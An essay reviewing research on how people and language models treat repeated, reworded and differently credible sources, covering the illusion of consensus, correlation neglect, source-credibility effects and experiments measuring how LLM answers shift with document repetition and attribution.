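A reader with several articles open at once should find it easier to spot a shared origin, because each article names the person it relies on and the reader doesn't have to remember who said what. Articles often share an origin. For example, Harvey and colleagues (2018) examined 45 blogs that denied climate science and found that 80% cited one other blog, *Polar Bear Science*, whose author had done no original research on the subject.

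In one experiment by Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), participants read news articles that supported a claim, for instance that a new tax policy would boost economic growth. For some participants, each article cited a different expert, and for others, all the articles cited the same one. Both sets of articles raised confidence in the claim compared with a baseline that had no consensus, and participants did not distinguish between them. Yousif and colleagues called this the illusion of consensus.

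Later studies found that people were only somewhat sensitive to whether sources were independent. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) found that different experts persuaded people more than one expert did, but only when the materials strongly emphasised that the sources were independent. Alister and colleagues (2025) showed people mock social media posts about claims such as "narcissists are more politically engaged". Different experts were slightly more persuasive on average, but this effect came from a minority of participants, and only 23% consistently preferred independent agreement.

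These studies typically used three or four supporting reports. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, increased the number to ten. Participants read posts from invented news outlets about genetically modified crops, a subject on which most adults have no strong view. They first read one post in favour and one against, each citing an expert, and then read three rounds of three more favourable posts. In one group, each new post cited a different expert from a different institution. In the other, each new post came from a different outlet but cited the same expert as the first favourable post. After each round, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the crops were a good idea.

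The first three extra posts raised agreement in both groups. After that, agreement kept rising among people who saw new experts but levelled off among those who saw the same one again. The analysis covered 132 people. A second experiment, with 146 people and posts that opposed the crops, produced the same pattern with stronger statistical support. The Bayes factor for the interaction between the type of consensus and the number of posts, which measures how strongly the data favour including that interaction, was 6.7 in the first experiment and 38 in the second.

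The names of the experts must have mattered, because both groups read the same number of posts in favour of the same conclusion and only the second group's agreement levelled off. Too much repetition alone would not explain the difference. Other researchers have found that repetition adds little to the illusory truth effect after somewhere between five and ten exposures, and that very frequent repetition can even create distrust, but both groups saw the same amount of it.

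Even so, Connor Desai and colleagues gave their participants a good chance of noticing whether the posts cited one expert or several. Each post named its expert, and little besides the name could vary from post to post. The researchers also excluded people who did badly on a memory test for the names. For example, they removed anyone in the one-expert group who picked out more than two names. Across both groups and all the tests of memory and understanding, they excluded 19 of 151 people in the first experiment and 16 of 162 in the second. Some of those people may have been the most likely to mistake one expert for several. Readers of real news seldom see the same name ten times in a few minutes, so they would probably be worse at noticing that several reports cite the same expert.

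The early rise in the one-expert group also needs explaining, because the expert had already given an opinion in the first favourable post, and the three other outlets that reported it added nothing about the crops. Some participants in earlier studies said that an expert whom everyone cites must be especially credible. As with the weather forecaster and her followers, this can justify some extra confidence after the first few citations, but much less after that. A rise that levels off therefore fits probability theory better than a flat line would, although nobody knows how large the early rise should have been.

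### Correlation neglect

No one can say exactly how confident a person should be about genetically modified crops after reading ten posts, so economists use numerical problems instead. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann asked participants to estimate an unknown quantity from four equally accurate computer-generated signals. The best estimate was the average of the four.

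One group received the four signals separately. The other group received four reports. The first report was the first signal alone, and each of the other three was the average of the first signal and a new one. Participants knew how the reports were made, so they could recover each new signal by doubling the average and subtracting the first signal. Both groups therefore had the same information.

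If the four signals are 200, 100, 100 and 100, the best estimate is their average, 125. After mixing, the reports are 200, 150, 150 and 150. A participant who averages the reports gets 162.5, because the first signal has a weight of five eighths instead of one quarter. News reports can overlap in the same way if four journalists each do some reporting of their own but all read the same agency story first.

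Many participants treated the mixed reports roughly as if they were separate, which Enke and Zimmermann call correlation neglect. Their estimates leaned too far towards the first signal. Others corrected for the overlap well, so the average doesn't show the large differences between people.

Most participants had the arithmetic skills to find the right answer, but the researchers conclude that many people never think to look for the separate signals behind the reports when a problem is moderately complex. Participants' estimates improved considerably when the researchers directed their attention to those signals.

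This helps to explain why the other experiments disagree. Harkins and Petty told participants that the speakers had formed a committee, and the advantage of having three disappeared. Connor Desai and colleagues showed people the same expert's name ten times, and people eventually stopped responding to it. The four articles that Yousif and colleagues used gave people less opportunity to notice the shared origin, and Pillai and Fazio's participants would have had to recall the sources after reading 72 headlines. People seem able to discount a shared origin when they think about it, but often something has to bring it to their attention first. The studies also differ in their topics, measures and comparisons, and no single experiment has shown that this explains all the differences in their results.

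### How credibility affects people

In all of these experiments, the researchers tried to make the sources equally believable. Real sources differ in believability, and people respond to that, at least at first. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students articles on four disputed topics and changed only the name printed at the end. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of students considered trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3% considered trustworthy.

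The main analysis covers 61 students who attended all three sessions and read four articles each. Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which a student's opinion moved towards the article's position and subtracted those in which it moved away. The net figure was 23.0% of cases for trustworthy sources and 6.6% for untrustworthy ones. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, answering 84.0% and 81.5% of the quiz questions correctly. The effect varied by topic, and on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist changed slightly more minds than *Fortune* magazine did.

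Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, as the net change in opinion since before the reading had fallen to about 12% for trustworthy sources and risen to 14% for untrustworthy ones. Psychologists call the delayed rise a sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggest that students took in what the untrustworthy articles said but rejected it because of the source, and that over time they stopped connecting the content with the source. More than half could still name the source when asked, so they had not necessarily forgotten it. A reader who dismisses a manufacturer's press release today may therefore find its claims more convincing next month.

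Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, combined 54 data sets from studies that measured attitudes at least twice after a message. Credibility mattered most to people who had no existing attitude on the topic and could not form one from the message itself, perhaps because they knew little about the subject or saw the message only once. Its influence also faded quickly under those conditions. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) cite earlier experiments consistent with this, in which credibility had more effect on people with little personal stake in an issue.

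Repetition can make up for some lack of credibility. Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones even when the source was not credible, though they rated repeated statements from a credible source as truer still.

People seem to average what they hear from several sources of different quality. Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976) had participants combine information from sources of varying credibility, for example descriptions of a person by people who had known them for different lengths of time. A more credible source had more influence, but its influence shrank if the other source was credible too. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) report the same pattern for judgements of used cars, people and numerical quantities, with each piece of information counting for less as the number of pieces grows.

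Averaging works well for a price or a measurement but badly for a yes-or-no claim. Suppose a reader's belief in a claim starts at 50 out of 100, each report supports the claim at 80, and the reader averages the starting point and the reports with equal weight. One report moves belief to 65, two to 70 and three to 72.5. Belief never passes 80 however many reports agree, although independent reports should together justify more confidence than any one of them. If the second report supports the claim at only 60, belief even falls from 65 to about 63, when any independent report that favours the claim should raise it.

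## Does a model believe a claim more when its context repeats it?

Many language models accept a claim more readily when their context repeats it. The effect ranges from no change to a reversed answer, and its cause is still uncertain.

The first tests used a method from psychology. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) looked for the illusory truth effect in OpenAI's GPT-3 model text-davinci-003. They had 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants rate 32 statements, such as "Death Metal is very popular in Finland", each for truth, interest, cheerfulness or importance. Everyone then rated a second set of 32, half of them repeated from the first. Because the model has no memory between prompts, its second prompt included the earlier statements and ratings. When the first rating was for something other than truth, having seen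 a statement before raised its later truth rating by 0.54 points for the model and 0.26 for people, on a six-point scale. Repetition did not significantly raise ratings of interest, cheerfulness or importance in either group.

Other early researchers gave models documents that disagreed. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* cites *Tug-of-War between Knowledge*, by Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), as early evidence that a model's decision depends on how often a piece of evidence appears. But *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) reports that three closed models tended to give uncertain answers when several pieces of evidence conflicted.

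### Repeated posts in a news feed

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested four newer models on the statements that Griffin and colleagues had written. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts. One post appeared in every feed, and the other 15 appeared once each. The model could comment on, reshare or ignore each post. It then used a scale of 1 to 7 to rate the repeated statement and three it had not seen.

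The researchers wanted to separate the illusory truth effect from mere exposure, the tendency to view something more favourably because it is familiar. If familiarity alone caused the effect, repetition should raise ratings of importance, interest and cheerfulness as well as truth. The table gives the difference in ratings between repeated and unseen statements.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Cheerfulness |
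|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose most, and that Qwen shows a mere exposure effect. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell, and GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly. The difference between Gemma and Qwen hardly matters to someone relying on their answers, since both rated repeated statements about a full point truer, a much larger rise than Griffin and colleagues found in people.

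However, the experiment compares five appearances with none. The first post already asserts the statement, which is some evidence for it, and nobody knows how much of the rise came from the other four. The model's own comments and reshares may also have influenced its later ratings. The unrelated posts mattered too, since differences between feeds accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings, about as much as differences between the statements. All four models are small, and larger ones might behave differently.

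### One document rewritten many times

A search agent is more likely to encounter repetition as several pages that answer the same question. Atharv Naphade built GroupQA, the dataset behind *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, to imitate this. GPT-4o wrote questions on 95 topics, such as "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?" For each question, Naphade searched Google for statements of the "yes" and "no" answers. He kept the most relevant paragraph of each page and had two models label which side it supported. He dropped questions with evidence on only one side. The remaining 1,635 questions have an average of 9.2 documents each, split almost evenly between yes and no. The models being tested saw only the text, without site names, web addresses or dates.

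Naphade tested DeepSeek-R1-8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, all well behind today's leading models. When given every document for a question, the models agreed with the majority of the documents 68% to 73% of the time. These rates are a weak measure of the documents' influence, because a model may have agreed with the majority before reading them. Llama agreed with the majority on 69% of questions, but the documents changed only 12% of its answers, so it must have agreed on at least 57% of questions before reading anything.

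In the main experiment, Naphade took 200 questions and, for each one, added up to ten documents to the model's context, one at a time, all opposing its initial answer. The documents were different web pages in one condition and different rewrites of a single page in the other, written by a GPT-4o model told to keep the meaning and vary the wording. He recorded how often the answer flipped and, when it did, how many documents it took on average.

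| Model | Flipped by distinct documents | Flipped by rewrites | Distinct documents needed | Rewrites needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Rewrites flipped more answers than distinct documents did in every model, but when distinct documents did flip an answer, they did so faster. A second rewrite should change nothing, but the averages in the last column are well above one, so some answers must have stayed the same after the first version and flipped after a later one.

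Naphade concludes that the models mistake repetition for consensus and follow surface cues, such as how often words occur, instead of judging the evidence. To support that conclusion, the experiment would have to show that the models favored the rewrites because they were repetitive, not because they differed from the distinct documents in some other way.

### Were the two sets of documents comparable?

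The sets of documents and rewrites may also have differed in size. Questions in GroupQA average fewer than five documents on each side, while the rewriting model could always produce ten. If Naphade used whatever documents each question had, the rewrites had more chances to flip an answer. Each additional text also changes the prompt, and an answer near 0.5 can flip after almost any change.

The documents also varied greatly in quality. The labelling models rated three quarters of them weak, and only 42% of questions had a strong document. One of the "no" documents on whether the diamond industry helps mining regions is a reference-list entry, with authors, title and journal but no argument. Naphade considered the strength ratings too subjective to use, so he did not match the distinct documents for strength with the one that was rewritten.

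It is hard to say which condition this favoured. A set of five distinct documents is more likely to include a strong one, which ought to help, but it may also include several that barely address the question, which could weaken the overall impression. The rewriting model may also have turned a ragged web excerpt into a clear argument. For Llama, distinct documents did better when the context held only one or two texts. With a single text, there is no repetition, so any gap would mean that the originals and the rewrites were not equally persuasive to begin with. A fairer test would have the same model rewrite everything, then compare four versions of one document with one version each of four documents that are equally persuasive on their own.

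The gaps for Llama and Qwen, both under seven points, may also reflect sampling error. With 200 questions, chance could produce a gap of about nine points in one model if the two conditions used separate questions, and somewhat less if they shared them. The gap runs in the same direction in all four models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they may all be responding to the same quirks in the documents. In his appendix, Naphade describes rewrites more cautiously as "often matching or approaching the power of distinct evidence", which is the safer reading but still conflicts with probability theory.

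Because the experiment's texts don't name their sources, a model can't be sure whether five similar texts come from one press office or five reporters, so some extra confidence after several rewrites is defensible. That uncertainty could justify counting rewrites as separate reports, but hardly justifies preferring them to an equal number of equally strong distinct documents. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would discount five rewrites that all named the same press office, or trust them more if each named a different newspaper.

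*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* provides better-controlled evidence for a repetition effect. In tests on six open models, four copies of one passage moved the probability of the answer it supported by 9 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. In a smaller test, three models wrote out an answer and a sentence of explanation, and copying moved the answers by 16 to 21 points. Differences in passage quality cannot explain these shifts, because the extra passages were identical to the first.

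### When repetition does not help

Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, object that GroupQA does not separate the effect of repetition from what the models already believed, so they asked about fictional events instead. Without documents, their models (1 to 12 billion parameters) answered at most 3% of the questions correctly.

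The researchers then gave each model up to five documents, which were identical copies of one document, rewrites of it, or texts from different genres, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry. GPT-4o had found the answer in every original document on its own. Additional copies and rewrites did not significantly improve accuracy, but documents from different genres improved it by 17% to 47%. The researchers checked that this gain did not come merely from adding a document that stated the answer more explicitly.

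These results don't necessarily contradict GroupQA, because the two experiments measure different things. Ross and colleagues never gave a model conflicting documents, so it only had to find the answer, not choose between competing claims. Once a model has found the answer, repetition can increase its confidence without improving its accuracy. Their result does make it less likely that the repetition effect occurs because models understand a text better after reading it several times. If they did, extra copies should have helped the models that missed the answer the first time.

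Repetition also had less effect in GroupQA when the context included both sides. Naphade started some contexts with one document for each answer and then added more on one side. The models needed more documents to change their answers, and changed them less often. Distinct documents now counted for more than rewrites with Llama, as they should, but rewrites still counted for more with some of the smaller models.

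One possible reason is that an opposing document leads the model to compare the two sides, but Naphade did not test this. The models did point out the contradiction in at least 89.8% of cases, and they correctly identified which side each document took at least 76.2% of the time. A search that returns even one dissenting page may therefore offer some protection against many rewrites, though the number of rewrites would still matter.

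The order of the documents had a small effect. Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when a supporting document came before an opposing one than when it came after.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning moved the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. Naphade concludes that the reasoning only rationalises the answer, but this goes too far. His prompt asked for the reasoning after the model had already answered, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that reason first. The average could also hide larger changes on individual questions, because rises on some can cancel falls on others.

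The same problem affects his claim that larger models are harder to sway. The curve he fitted to ten models puts the average change for a model with 70 billion parameters at about 0.12, but he reports a change of only 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B. That figure matches the difference between Llama's average probability of "yes" before and after reading, where increases and decreases cancel out. When every document opposed the initial answer, Llama changed its answer almost as often as the much smaller DeepSeek model.

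Users cannot rely on a model to report which documents swayed it, either. On 200 questions, Naphade asked Llama which document would change its answer most if he removed it. He then removed each document in turn and measured the change. Llama named the right one 26% of the time, which is better than the roughly one in nine expected from guessing but still usually wrong. The test is also hard to pass when documents overlap. If three pages make the same argument, removing any one leaves the other two, so the "most influential" document may have only slightly more effect than the others.

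### Three explanations for the effect

The simplest explanation is that models match repeated text. Real text often repeats words, so models learn to assign a higher probability to a word that has already appeared several times. If the documents mention Lima four times and Quito once, this habit alone could make a model more likely to answer Lima.

Matching of this kind cannot easily explain the GroupQA results, where the rewrites used new words and the answer was always "yes" or "no". *Record Grouping* tests the idea more directly. It presented 160 words from one document either as one record or as four records of 40 words each, in the same order. Splitting them raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 points, even though no word appeared more often. Some of that gain came from the additional headings and labels. With those held constant, the gain was 1 to 13 points.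 It was positive in all 16 comparisons, although four of the confidence intervals included zero. The number of separate items therefore seems to matter in addition to the words. This did not hold for every model. In a further test with invented products, splitting text from one source made Mistral-7B less likely to favour it.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, showed models a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, either as a proposed answer or as a number from an unrelated problem. Llama-3.1-8B adopted it 86% of the time in the first case and 33% in the second, so it responded to how the number was presented as well as to the number itself. In a Qwen model, however, the unrelated number gained even more probability than the proposed answer did. Text matching may explain more of this effect in some models than in others.

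A second explanation is that models have learned to treat frequency as a sign of truth. A question like "What is the capital of France?" has one correct answer and many wrong ones, so the correct answer probably appears in ordinary text far more often than any particular wrong one. A model trained on such text could learn that repeated claims tend to be true and apply the same rule to its context. The rule would be useful on average but would fail when one party writes all the sources.

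If this is right, repetition should raise judgements of truth more than other judgements. The results from text-davinci-003 and Gemma fit that prediction, but Qwen's importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings, and GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not rise at all. These tests are indirect. A direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would be to train otherwise identical models on different texts, with repeated claims mostly true in one set and mostly false in the other, and see whether the repetition effect reversed.

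The third explanation starts from what the model believed before it read anything. Kawada and Kellis give the example of 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, and a calculator that reports 137. They measure how probable the model considers each number before and after it sees such a report. Their formula for the change is

log-odds after = *w* × log-odds before + *t*

Here the odds compare the proposed answer with the right one, *t* is the effect of the report, and *w* is the share of the model's earlier leaning that it keeps. A reader who follows Bayes' rule has a *w* of 1, because new evidence should add to old evidence without erasing it. In nine models doing arithmetic, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65.

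The models were still more likely to accept answers to which they already gave a high probability. Gemma-4-31B accepted ordinary wrong numbers 6% of the time and its own most common mistake 65% of the time. The same repeated text could therefore flip one answer but not another, depending on the model's initial probabilities. GroupQA's flip rates combine questions where the model was nearly undecided with ones where it was almost certain.

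The formula also predicts the effect of a second message, because the belief left by the first becomes the starting point for the second. Suppose *w* is 0.5, *t* is 3 and the model starts undecided, with log-odds of 0. The first message moves the log-odds to 3, the second to 0.5 × 3 + 3 = 4.5, and the third to 5.25. They never pass 6, however many messages follow. For a Bayesian reader who received independent messages of the same strength, the log-odds would go from 3 to 6 to 9 and keep rising. The model's behaviour resembles the averaging that Birnbaum and Stegner found in people.

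Kawada and Kellis tested this prediction with two different messages that proposed the same answer. The second message added less than the first, as the formula predicts. The shortfall was 39% to 71% of the first message's effect, compared with a predicted 47% to 91%. Later messages also had more influence than earlier ones, the opposite of the order effect in GroupQA. The two experiments differ in almost everything else, including the type of question (arithmetic versus controversial questions), so it isn't safe to generalise from either order effect.

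The formula fails for exact repeats. It predicts that a model will treat a repeated message like any other second message of the same strength, but the models largely discounted repeats, roughly as probability theory requires. This is hard to reconcile with *Record Grouping*, where four copies gained 9 to 52 points. The results may differ because a single report in the arithmetic tests multiplied the odds of the proposed answer by at least 1,000, leaving little for a repeat to add. Models may also recognise a repeat more easily when it is a short calculator report than when it is a passage of prose among other passages. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of material under the same conditions.

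Dependence on the prior state is therefore the best tested of the three explanations, but the tests cover only short messages about problems with definite answers. It can explain diminishing returns and differences between questions. It doesn't explain why rewrites would flip more answers than distinct documents, so if that result holds in a fairer comparison, something else must contribute to it.

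A model might even recognise a rewrite and still count it as separate evidence. Kawada and Kellis gave models logic puzzles together with proposed solutions that broke the rules. Qwen3-32B rejected every solution when asked to check them, but adopted every one when asked to solve the puzzles with the same solutions on offer. If the same gap exists for repeated reports, a model could correctly identify five pages as versions of one press release and still answer as though five reporters had confirmed the claim.

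## Can the number of sources outweigh their credibility?

Enough weak sources should outweigh a strong one if they are independent. Suppose a civil registry is right about yes-or-no claims 90% of the time and a social media user 65% of the time. If the registry affirms a claim, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of 9, and each independent user who denies it divides them by 1.86. Three denials divide the odds by 6.4, which is not enough to outweigh the registry, but four divide them by 11.9, which is enough. If one user posts the same denial four times, it still counts only once, and the odds stay at almost 5 to 1 in the registry's favour.

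To get such cases right, a model has to give credible sources more weight and count how many sources make a claim, not how often the claim appears. Most models give credible sources more weight to some extent. In the main experiment on counting sources, showing one user's information twice influenced models almost as much as adding a second user did.

### How much does credibility count?

Early results suggested that signs of credibility made little difference. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) collected web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The researchers gave models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, one paragraph for each answer and measured each paragraph's "win rate", or how often a model's answer agreed with it.

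The researchers then had another model edit the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective made no difference to the win rate or lowered it, compared with a baseline of adding "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Paragraphs did much better when they began with a sentence stating that they were about the question. Relevance therefore mattered more than the features that make people trust a text. But the models being tested didn't see web addresses, dates or page headings, so the experiment measured how they respond to credible-looking text, not to credible publishers.

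Schuster and colleagues tested the effect of the source itself on 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They attached four kinds of invented source to their pairs of conflicting tables: government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

One pair of tables describes a fictional small business owner, Sarah Kim. The tables agree on her height, profession, eye colour and all other details except her date of birth, which is 14 August 1987 in one and 15 October 1986 in the other. The researchers attribute the 1987 table to the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and the 1986 table to a social media user. The model's preference for the registry is how many percentage points these labels add to the probability it gives the 1987 date. The reported preferences are averages over thousands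 of pairs.

Every model preferred a table with any of the four kinds of source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had a source, 11 of the 13 models preferred those from government agencies and newspapers to those from individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. This ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instruction or changed the labels on the answers. But when they removed the prompt's references to sources, the preference for attributed tables became weaker, and an individual's name no longer helped in every model.

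The models also tended to favour more popular sources, preferring newspapers with a circulation of at least 25,000 over those with 5,000 or less, and users with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. To check that the models weren't just favouring larger numbers, Schuster and colleagues replaced the word "circulation" with "Article ID", and the preference disappeared. As with the weather forecaster, a large following can be some evidence of reliability, though it is easy to inflate. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

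Real publishers have reputations that a model may have learned in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models pairs of articles with the same meaning, attributed them to different outlets or journals, and asked which was better. The larger models, such as GPT-4.1 Mini, had strong preferences and largely agreed with one another, while the smallest had weak preferences. Some preferences were sensible. Models chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time on health, but 19% of the time on computer vision.

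The labels also mattered when the articles differed. For each of 3,855 news events, Khan and colleagues offered each model three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce this effect.

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found a similar pattern in citations. They gave five models a question and two articles about the same event, one from each side of American politics. GPT-4o gave about 55% of its citations to the left-leaning outlet and 45% to the right-leaning one. This modest difference came mostly from the outlets' names. Removing the names made the difference much smaller in all five models, and swapping them nearly reversed it. GPT-4o identified an article's political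 leaning 64% of the time from the text alone and over 99% from the outlet's name alone.

A source's name is useful evidence only if it is genuine. Kawada and Kellis report that a model gives a message more or less weight depending on its claimed origin, even when nothing in the context confirms the claim. An article falsely attributed to a reputable source can therefore gain influence from that source's name.

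### Stated preferences and actual choices

A model's answers about which sources are more credible don't reliably predict which ones it will follow. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing any tables. They did this for 15 kinds of comparison, such as newspapers against individuals, which gave 195 cases. In 139 cases, the model's stated preference matched its choices between tables but was stronger. In 38 cases, about one in five, the model significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when choosing between tables.

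Most of the reversals occurred where a model's choices had differed from those of other models. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B were the only models whose choices favoured information from younger people over older people, but both stated the opposite preference when asked. Agreement between models was therefore higher for stated preferences (0.77) than for choices (0.59), on a scale where 1 means that all models rank the sources identically.

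Khan and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-4.1 Mini. When asked directly, it seemed to favour accounts with fewer followers, but when it compared articles, it gave more weight to accounts with more followers. Wan and colleagues had models rate each paragraph from 1 to 5 for how convincing it was, and the ratings had little relation to the win rates. A developer who wants to know which sources a model will follow needs to test it on the task it will perform.

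### Two users against one registry

Schuster and colleagues then tested the least preferred kind of source against the most preferred, with more than one source on the less preferred side. In Sarah Kim's case, the registry supports the 1987 date in a single table, and social media users support the 1986 date in one of three arrangements. The results table shows how far each arrangement moved the models' preferences, on average, from the baseline of one user and one table.

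| Social media side | Users | Tables | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| Two users named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

All 13 models came to prefer the social media side in both arrangements with two tables, but they continued to prefer the registry when there were two users above one table.

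Showing one user's table twice moved the models' preferences by 30.0 points, while adding a second user who shared the same table moved them by only 6.2. When there were already two tables, attributing the second to a different user added just 3.9 points. If the models had been counting sources, two users would have had about the same effect whether or not they shared a table, and repeating one user's table would have had no effect. Most of the apparent majority effect in the first arrangement is therefore a repetition effect.

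Siding with two users against a registry can be reasonable. If the users found Kim's birthday separately, their agreement would be strong evidence, because two people who each got the date wrong would be unlikely to choose the same wrong day. But their tables match in all twelve fields, which could mean that one user copied the other. The model cannot check this, and it is hard to say how far its preference should move. This difficulty doesn't arise when one user's table appears twice, because the second appearance contains no new information about Kim.

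The comparison between the two arrangements with two users is less clear-cut. Two names above one table could look like a joint statement, and a model might reasonably give that less weight than two separate statements, just as Harkins and Petty's three speakers became less persuasive once they were a committee. That could explain some of the gap between 33.9 and 6.2, but not why a single user's repeated table had such a large effect.

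Schuster and colleagues interpret the result as a preference for repeated tokens. But a second table both repeats the text and adds a separate item to the context, and their experiment can't distinguish these two effects. *Record Grouping* found that splitting a passage into more items can make it more influential even when no words are added. The models may therefore have responded to the number of tables as well as to the repeated words.

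Repetition could make up for having no source. Gemma-3-4B preferred a government table to an unattributed one by 29.6 points, but showing the unattributed table twice shifted the preference by 45.9 points, putting that table about 16 points ahead. Credibility still had some influence, since repetition had its largest effect when neither side named a source.

### What a warning achieves

Schuster and colleagues also told the models to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility and not let simple repetition influence the choice. This reduced the repetition effect, but only Llama-3.1-70B, the largest Llama model, went back to ranking sources as it had without repetition. A prompt about credibility that didn't mention repetition worked almost as well, so the explicit warning seems to have added little. The researchers got better results by training a small model further.

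The models in these experiments had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. This restriction matters more for repetition than for the ranking of sources, because a model that wrote out its reasoning might detect that the same username appeared above two tables, much as people correct for overlapping reports once something draws their attention to the overlap. Schuster and colleagues repeated the comparisons between single sources with "Can't be answered" as a third option, and 11 of the 13 models produced the same ranking. They do not report a similar test for repeated tables.

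The repeated tables were also exact copies, which a developer could remove before giving the model its input. The experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to a reworded copy, or to a second table that agreed on the birthday but differed in other details, as separately researched profiles would.

### Do newer models weigh credibility better?

The models that Schuster and colleagues tested are well behind today's leading ones. Newer models are good at recognising which source is more reliable, but they differ greatly in how much they use this information. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models short scenarios in which two sources disagreed. Each scenario included how often each source's earlier reports had been correct. They asked which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which report the model would support. They then swapped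 the two records and asked again.

| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the exchange (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

A reader who must choose between two reports that differ only in their sources' records should support the source with the better record. Swapping the records should reverse every choice, a change of 100 points, and it did for GPT-6 Sol. Qwen3.8-27B nearly always identified the source with the better record, but swapping the records did not change its overall choices.

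A small change doesn't mean that a model ignores evidence in general. In another part of the test, Zhang and colleagues varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. A model that weighs sources well would use both a source's record and its independence. GPT-6 Sol responded most to the record but was among the models that responded least to independence, perhaps because the record had already decided nearly all of its choices.

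Models can also be led to rely more on sources' records. Two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters did so when Zhang and colleagues restated the facts for them. Adding a written principle for weighing evidence increased this reliance further, by 39 and 47 points over a structured list of the evidence alone. The models could evidently use the records but did not do so by default.

A single source can outweigh several others. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace conversation in which colleagues discussed a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In one version, a senior partner, a bank and one of the company's customers put it at 80% to 85%, while an analyst put it at 49%. The model then gave its own estimate, which the researchers scored from 0 (matching the average of the other three sources) to 1 (matching the analyst's figure).

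An analyst who only stated a figure had almost no influence. In three scenarios, the analyst also described a plausible method, with 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts and a margin of error. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged a score of 0.68 in these scenarios and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.58. Four of the six models scored above 0.5. In the example above, a score of 0.68 means an estimate of about 60%, closer to the analyst's figure than to the others' average. Giving the analyst extra weight was reasonable because the other sources had not explained where their figures came from.

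The models gave nearly as much weight to an analyst whose statistics were impossible. In one version, the analyst claimed to know the figure to within 0.03 percentage points, far more precisely than 2,400 accounts allow. All six models identified this flaw at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim by itself. Yet in the conversations with impossible statistics, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.48. Telling the models to check the statistics made several of them give the analyst less weight, even when the statistics were valid.

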